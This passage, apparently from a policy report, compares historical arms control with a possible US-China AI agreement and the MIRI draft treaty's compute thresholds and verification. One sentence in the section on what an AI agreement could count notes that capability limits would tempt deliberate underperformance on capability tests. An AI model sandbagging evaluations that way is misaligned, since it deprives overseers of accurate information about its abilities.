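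Japan had to accept the most awkward terms. Its navy wanted at least 70% of American strength, which its planners thought it needed to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. The Americans would not go above 60%. Katō consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo, who replied that if the conference failed, a much fiercer race would follow and Japan could not match American numbers. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the United States and Britain promised, in return for the lower ratio, not to turn their Pacific islands into bases for challenging Japan. The promise covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight near Japan without a major base nearby, so Japan's position was stronger than the 60% ratio suggested.

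Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, concludes that American shipbuilding capacity mattered more than the ships already afloat. Japan and Britain settled because they expected to lose a shipbuilding race. He also argues that arms control usually ratifies what governments have already decided to do, and the budget troubles of all three governments support this argument. But Japan's naval leaders expected to build faster if the talks failed. Their restraint depended on American restraint, and the treaty gave each side a reason to expect the other to limit its building.

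The bargain divided the Japanese navy. Katō Tomosaburō thought the ratio helped Japan by limiting two countries that could otherwise outbuild it. Another senior officer, Katō Kanji, reportedly shouted with tears in his eyes that war with America had begun that day. The government of a country that is behind can accept an unequal limit while the people who must live under it wait to get rid of it.

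### The race moves to cruisers and carriers

The treaty allowed any warship below capital-ship size to displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. It did not limit the number of these ships, so the navies promptly built cruisers up to the permitted size. Japan's cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than America's, and its navy intended them to replace the battleships it had given up. Costlow quotes the historian Stephen Roskill's conclusion that the conference had ensured a large increase in the size and armament of cruisers. The powers failed to agree on a cruiser limit at Geneva in 1927 and reached one only in London in 1930, eight years after the original treaty.

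By limiting capital ships, which they considered decisive, the powers helped to develop the aircraft carriers that later replaced them. The treaty limited carriers too, but most navies had few or none, so they had used little of their allowances. It also let each country convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton think these rules did much to encourage carrier building and the carrier's later importance in naval warfare.

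### The atomic plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. That January, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. The report proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. A government caught mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. Countries could still run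 power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the report wrongly treated as unusable in a bomb.

In case the arrangement collapsed, the consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if governments seized the plants on their own soil. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators.

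President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it substantially. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a rival plan a few days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the plans in detail.

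| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | The Authority owns it all | Private industry, with inspection or licences | No international ownership |
| First steps | Disclosure and handover in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
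| Violators | Exposed by the Authority's monopoly | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punished under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The dispute over the order of steps was the hardest to resolve. Each side proposed a sequence that was safe for itself if the other cheated halfway through. If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs, and it would have known where the Soviet uranium and laboratories were, which would have helped it to bomb them. If the Gromyko Plan had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, while the Soviet Union could have continued a secret programme.

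Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, criticized his own government's plan. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

Baruch focused mostly on the veto. The Soviet Union, like the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, could block any Council action, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic matters. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted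 for his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it.

### Why control of the atom failed

A better American offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe describe several connected causes, with the basic strategic obstacles also confusing policymakers and weakening support for international control in both countries. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Western Europe against the larger Soviet army. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets for American bombers.

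The United States also overestimated how long its nuclear monopoly would last. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with an automobile. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Officials who expected to stay ahead for many years had seen little reason to bargain away their lead while it still had value in negotiations.

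Zaidi and Dafoe think that control might have been possible if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, because a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find. They also list less likely possibilities, such as the Soviet Union accepting junior status or leaders worrying much more about the distant future. This is informed speculation about one case, and historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

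### Missiles, 1987 and 1991

The superpowers' later treaties fit this explanation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the United States first tried to preserve its nuclear advantage by building more weapons. Much of that advantage disappeared in the 1960s, by which time each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Both worried about new weapons that might upset the balance, and they began to limit those weapons by treaty.

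The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. In 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of the longer-range ground-launched missiles and the United States had none in Europe, President Reagan proposed banning them. Moscow refused to give up existing missiles in exchange for planned American ones. It agreed only after American missiles had arrived in Europe and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. The Soviet Union then destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union could accept the larger cut because both sides ended at zero and the treaty removed American missiles that threatened it.

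The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, carrying 6,000 warheads. Both had declared just over 10,000 warheads, so an equal ceiling required roughly equal cuts. They made the cuts over seven years, with equal interim ceilings after three and five years. If the treaty had collapsed partway through, neither side would have been far behind, whereas one side would have been left exposed if either 1946 plan had collapsed.

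START also shows how negotiators can count something that is hard to see. Silos, submarines and bombers are visible from satellites, but the warheads inside a missile are not. The negotiators therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and counted missiles. They also counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as carrying one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Both sides knew these figures were imperfect but accepted them because, with thousands of weapons left on each side, a few hundred extra warheads would not have won a war.

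### What an AI agreement could count

The most direct approach would be to limit what AI models can do, but nobody has a dependable unit for measuring this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they consider current measurements of capability imprecise and often wrong. A developer under a capability limit would also have a reason to make its model do badly on capability tests.

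AI chips, counted in H100-equivalents, are the closest counterpart to tonnage. But battleships had only one use, whereas the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a bank's software or help design medicines. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major economic technology, while the commercial value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s. A cap on total chips would therefore require members to give up much more than they did by scrapping battleships.

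A cap on training compute would leave the chips available for other work, much as a naval treaty could have let the powers keep their battleships but limited how far they sailed. But because the cap would limit an activity, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

International ownership would avoid some of these difficulties, and several authors have proposed that a single international project conduct all advanced AI research. Rendall and colleagues warn that such plans face some of the same obstacles as proposals for international control of atomic energy. One is that governments would have to hand over their best models and researchers before they knew that the project would survive. The 1946 plan to spread plants among countries would also work badly for AI, because a government that copied the model weights would have the project's main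 product, rather than just the one plant it could get by seizing a uranium facility.

### Whether the leader and the follower would agree

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the leading American companies. The estimate is a year old, and it is only approximate because tests of capability are unreliable. Still, it suggests that the two countries are much closer than the superpowers were in 1946, when the Soviet Union was three years from its first bomb. An American government that understood this would have less reason to count on a long monopoly.

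A six-month lead may still be a large military advantage if models improve quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. This makes rough equality less reassuring than it was under START. If a small lead in AI could be decisive, the country behind would fear an agreement that froze the gap, while its rival would fear one that let it catch up.

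A common cap on training compute would not make the two sides equal. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. If the whole six-month gap came from better algorithms, the follower would therefore need about 1.7 times as much compute to match the leader. That is close to the naval ratio of 5:3, but in the follower's favour, and an American government would find it hard to defend such a concession at home. The leader's advantage would shrink if its methods leaked.

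China might still accept a frozen gap if, like Japan, it expected to fall further behind in an open race. Japan also received the freeze on Pacific bases, and China could ask for something equivalent, such as fewer restrictions on chips for permitted uses. If China expected to overtake the United States, it would have as little reason to accept a freeze as Stalin had. How each government expects the race to go therefore matters as much as the present gap, and the two governments may disagree about both.

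Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to win such a race. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear competition and no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to build ASI first. They add that Washington has allowed sales of some powerful chips to China, which would be odd if it were determined to win. They think American talk of a race could provoke a real one. But public behaviour is limited evidence, and an American president would want more before giving up a lead.

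The halt in the MIRI draft most resembles the INF Treaty, because it would bar both sides from building ASI. If the first step required China to reveal all its data centres while American companies kept training, China would face the Soviet problem of 1946, since the list could be used to pick targets for sabotage. Having both countries stop their largest training runs on the same day would be closer to the naval approach. This would be cheaper than scrapping ships because the chips would survive, but having the chips would also let either country quickly start again.

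Negotiators would also have to work faster than usual. The START talks took nine years. Fujimoto and Benz see this as a particular difficulty for AI, which may change substantially during negotiations. A country six months behind the leader could pass the level the leader had reached when talks began before the two had agreed on what to count.

### Where competition would move

If governments capped the compute for each training run but not the number of runs, developers would probably train many models just below the limit, as navies built cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons. They could also let a finished model work longer on each problem, or train a small model on the answers of a larger model built before the cap. The leading developer would benefit most from that last method because it would have the best older models.

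Better algorithms are the most worrying substitute for compute. The naval powers left cruiser numbers unlimited at first and took eight years to agree on a limit. If the compute needed for a given result kept falling at the same yearly rate for eight years, developers would need only about 1/6,500 of the starting amount. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research address this directly, though research is much harder to count than chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build ASI on widely available hardware, even if large data centres are limited.

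They therefore put more hope in joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if limits fail. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Work by Jeffrey Ding that Hatz reviews suggests sharing is easiest for simple devices. Sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Methods for controlling an advanced AI model could be harder still to share, since some might also help a rival build a more capable one.

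## How members check that others keep the agreement

A member that keeps to the agreed limits needs to know that its rivals do too. It can watch them with spies and satellites, or ask them to open their sites and records. Inspectors get better evidence, but they also see things unrelated to the agreement that a rival could use in a war.

### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse weapons inspections because inspectors would learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show a rival how best to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and model it mathematically. They find fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their weapons, incomplete because a state that intends to comply could let its rival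 inspect.

In the model, one state can arm secretly while another watches it. The watcher rewards the first state for not arming, for example with a better settlement of their disputes, and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. The deal can hold only if the expected loss from detection is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the model's discount on future gains, that a secret programme costs 2 units a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 100 units to its owner. A year of cheating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 units. Suppose the deal also saves the two states 20 units in total, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. The cheat loses this reward if the programme produces the weapon, because everyone then knows about it, or if the watcher discovers the programme while it is unfinished.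 If the watcher discovers an unfinished programme with probability p, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9p), which equals the 8-unit gain from cheating when p is one third. If the weapon were worth 200 units, a year of cheating would be worth 18, and the watcher would need about an 89% chance of discovering the unfinished programme.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum openness the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because what inspectors learn would help the watcher in a war or an arms race. If they learn enough, the watcher would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. In their model, no settlement can satisfy both states if what the watcher could get by attacking, plus what the other state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, exceeds the total value of peace. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the minimum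 openness is no higher than the maximum. If inspections with a 70% chance of success revealed enough to make an attack worthwhile, the states in the second example could not agree on any level of inspection.

States can sometimes check compliance with spies and satellites alone, which allows what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, one without inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which inspections that reveal whether a state is complying may also expose its other secrets. This trade-off is mild when the weapon is large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian, and when the state keeps few other secrets at the same sites. It is severe when inspectors must search many military bases for something small.

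One surprising result is that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. A strong temptation to cheat makes inspection more necessary, but prevents agreement only when inspection is also dangerous.

### What the historical tests show

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races, which by their count make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because nobody could hide one. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. Aircraft were harder because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have handled this problem, since Allied officers had supervised German disarmament after 1918 and even the French thought the supervision had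 worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors. Its military stocks were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned how weak Britain was, it would stop trusting the British promise to defend it. The powers never agreed to limit air or land forces.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear missile forces. By 1972, when they limited missile launchers in the SALT I agreement, each could count the other's silos from space. Satellites were not enough to verify the INF Treaty because the missiles it covered moved around on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. For one missile plant, the Americans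 devised a sensor that could detect whether a banned missile was leaving, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar problem with the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question members of the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. The same office protected him, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden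 weapons.

The recordings are unusually direct evidence that the trade-off affected a government's decisions. Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off is much harder to establish, because Washington also wanted Saddam gone. In their INF Treaty case, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the risks of inspection, but they may have done so because Gorbachev badly wanted an agreement. The 40% figure measures the size of the arms races Coe and Vaynman studied, and much of that spending may have had other causes.

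### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq's hidden programme

The most developed inspection system is the one the IAEA runs for the NPT. A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and rely on seals and cameras between visits. Scher and colleagues cite more than 700 declared facilities, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

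The inspectors formally aim to detect, in a timely way, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think this is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

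Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium with undeclared equipment, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the inspectors were checking. With six months between visits, the inspectors might have noticed too late that fuel was missing.

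The safeguards were designed to check that declared material stayed where it was, so a state could pass every check while running plants it had never declared. American intelligence also missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq hid parts of that programme and most of its biological one for years after the war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel.

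In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it reports much more, including its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice. They can also take swabs to look for traces left by handling uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

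Inspectors still do not get unlimited access. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that visits to the bases would also have shown the United States what to bomb, so Iran would probably have refused a deal that required them. The IAEA fills some of these gaps with intelligence from member states, which helped uncover Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium.

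### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use, so it saw little risk in a treaty that nobody could check. The Soviet Union also signed, then greatly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research.

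In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to visit. They learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Later attempts to add inspections to the convention failed. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) blames disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, but adds that biology is itself hard to inspect. He draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. Inspectors therefore have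 to look closely to tell what the fermenter is being used for, which could expose those secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Members declared 97 production facilities and about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. They had destroyed all of the declared weapons by 2023, and international inspectors confirmed the destruction. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, although it may cover equipment and documents unrelated to the accusation. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to stop it within 12 hours.

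No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection of another member in the more than 25 years the convention has been in force. When the convention's inspectors investigated chemical attacks in Syria, they used special missions instead. A challenge inspection that found nothing could embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation. The accuser might also have to reveal how it detected the suspected cheating, which would help others avoid detection later. The threat of an inspection may have discouraged some cheating, but nobody can measure that effect. It is also unknown how well the procedure would work against a powerful state that wanted to obstruct it.

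### The MIRI draft's thresholds

Scher and colleagues borrow from all these systems. Their draft would create a Coalition Technical Body, similar to the IAEA, and an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. How strictly a training run is checked would depend on how much compute it uses.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s at 50% use |
|---|---|---|
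| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | About 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than about 4 years |

The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download, and this rule is meant to stop people from improving them substantially.

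Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to fit the training thresholds, which require developers to report runs above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (16 × 989 trillion × 0.5). An unmonitored cluster of that size would therefore take about 15 days to reach the reporting threshold and about four years to reach the threshold for banned runs. Scher and colleagues give times half as long because they assume that developers use a less precise number format, in which the chips run twice as fast.

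The upper threshold serves the same purpose as the IAEA's significant quantity, but it has a much weaker basis. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They therefore set the limit below the compute used for leading models in 2025, which also leaves some margin for better algorithms.

Timely detection is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite hard to find. At half their peak speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, which is close to the IAEA's one-month detection goal for the most dangerous nuclear materials. A run just above the threshold should be well short of ASI, so members would probably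 have more time than this to respond. But Daley points out that finding a banned run is too late to serve as a warning if someone has already copied the finished model.

### The draft's inspections

Each member would have 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and could have declared tasks rerun to see whether the results match. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data so they could check that the run used only methods on an approved list.

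These rules could leave the same gap that Iraq exploited, because a register covers only the chips that members declare. Scher and colleagues therefore add intelligence gathering, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections. Nuclear safeguards don't protect whistleblowers. Adding that protection is an improvement, especially since defectors exposed much of what Iraq and the Soviet Union had hidden.

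The challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues propose are weaker than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they are modeled. Each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The proposal also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country and lets the accused state reject individual inspectors. A refusal would be an unreliable sign of guilt, since Iraq refused inspections when it had no weapons to hide. The two governments would have to rely on their own intelligence, as the superpowers did under SALT I.

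### What inspectors would learn

Like a battleship, a large data centre is expensive and hard to hide. Rivals can often spot it from its size and power use without its owner's help. But it also has permitted uses, as an aircraft factory did in the 1930s, and rivals can't tell from outside what its chips are doing. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, rivals might agree to limit the largest data centres without inspectors, but a limit on training would require inspectors.

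Daley applies their argument to an agreement between the United States and China under which each side declares its largest training runs. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computers for a war, which sites serve the military or the intelligence agencies, and how a leading company trains its models. Some of this information would help a rival catch up even if the rival never attacked.

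The location of the chips is another military secret, although intelligence agencies probably already know most of the large sites. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in fewer places, partly so that members could disable them more easily if someone broke the agreement. Concentrating the chips might deter violations, but it also gives a rival more to gain from a surprise attack, which makes a deal harder to reach in Coe and Vaynman's model.

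A neutral inspectorate could reduce these risks by reporting only whether each member complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, provided that both sides trust the inspectors to be honest and to keep spies out. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China, so that each could judge the evidence for itself. This would reassure governments that do not trust an international agency, but it would also give each country whatever the agency learned about the other. To offer some protection for secrets, military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, and challenge inspectors would report only what bears on the agreement.

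According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), technology that improves monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage. Daley expects AI to create this problem, because software that detects forbidden training can also infer a company's research schedule from harmless-looking records. A government has to consider what its rival could extract from those records years later with better software. If the government responds by sharing less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying and asks for more access.

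### Chips, fissile material and research

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas the operators of a plant that processes tonnes of liquid plutonium can never measure it perfectly. But to make a bomb, a state usually has to move material out of its declared location, and seals and cameras can reveal that. A data centre's operator, by contrast, can break a training limit without moving any chips, and the chips look the same afterwards.

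Inspectors of nuclear weapons rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, such as the neutron readings from Soviet missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers have no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Methods for examining how a model works internally are not yet mature enough for experts to accept their results as conclusive. Inspectors can avoid this difficulty by counting chips and computing operations, but those counts only show how much training took place.

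Research is harder to check than hardware because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The MIRI draft bans research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research into methods for training across many small sites, which would get around the limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could watch the people most able to do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

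These measures might well catch a large secret laboratory, since someone in it would probably talk. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group pursuing an unfamiliar approach could be hard to find. Interviews would also reveal a company's or an army's other secrets unless inspectors chose their questions very carefully. Approved training runs offer some protection, because using a new method in one would expose the forbidden research behind it.

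### How ready the methods are

AI verification is a young field, and most published work describes how checks could operate instead of testing them against a determined state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. In the leading approach, the "compute accounting" described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the claim is a register that a data centre keeps of everything its chips do. Verifiers repeat some of that work in another data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run, the first data centre has shown that it complied.

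To rule out a hidden training run, verifiers would have to account for nearly all of a data centre's computing. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. With the chips at half their peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 560,000 of these, or 8%. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would need less than 1% of the total. The margin for error would be even smaller at a larger site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats proving that the unaccounted hours are too few for such a run as a difficult step for most methods.

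*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that verifiers could later compare the recording with what the operator had declared. This would cover a whole cluster without a device on each chip. Verifiers would still need other methods to establish what the chips had computed.

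Some simpler measurements are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for their own business. Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for long periods, but so do climate models and molecular simulations. The same paper found no published study of how often power readings would produce a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman assume in their main model that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, but they note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply.

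The most convenient solution would be a chip that reported its own use and resisted tampering. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that developing one able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant recent progress. They thought replacing or modifying existing chips might then take another year or two. Until then, they would rely on inspectors inside the data centres.

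Governments that trust none of these methods have cruder options. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), they could show each other everything their chips are running, or switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they have no power. The MIRI draft also requires a shutdown wherever its technical body can't verify how chips are being used. A shutdown would be fairly easy to check and would reveal little, but members would lose all the legitimate services those chips provide. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell civilian ones from military ones, at enormous cost to their economies.

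Governments have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept, however good their instruments are. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government based its number on their measurements. The governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Washington and Beijing could reach a similar compromise on AI by limiting the data centres that satellites can find and leaving out what the chips inside them do.

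## How coalitions keep dangerous technology from outsiders

Members of an agreement can hold back a state that never joined by refusing to sell it equipment that it cannot make. Every supplier that can make the equipment has to refuse, because the state needs only one seller. Inspections can show whether members are keeping the agreement, but they can't restrain a state outside it.

### How supplier control works

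The governments that supply a technology start by agreeing on a list of goods to control. The list has to describe each item precisely, for example by a computer's speed or the number of axes along which a machine tool can cut, so that exporters and customs officers can tell what it covers. Governments argue little about weapons and mostly about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

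Each government then writes the list into its own law and requires exporters to get a licence. Officials ask who the buyer is, what it wants the goods for and whether it might pass them on. If they refuse a licence, they tell the other governments, since the buyer will probably take the same order elsewhere. The others promise not to approve an essentially identical sale, or at least to consult first. Without that promise, the country that refused would lose the business to a foreign competitor and the buyer would still get the goods. Smugglers can get around these controls with false paperwork, so governments also try to intercept shipments on the way.

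### CoCom and its exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries and Japan, later joined by Australia. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), CoCom had no treaty, no power to enforce its decisions, and probably no written founding agreement. It worked in secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their voters had known more about it. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a permanent staff of about a dozen and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000.

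At first the United States could use aid to put heavy pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. A 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to any ally that sold banned goods, but Washington never carried out the threat. The allies stayed in CoCom after the United States lost this leverage. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they fully accepted the need to keep weapons from communist countries. The French complained mainly about the controls on dual-use goods, and the West Germans mainly about inconsistent US policy and delays in licensing re-exports.

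The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. Some early entries made little strategic sense. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions a ban on typewriters.

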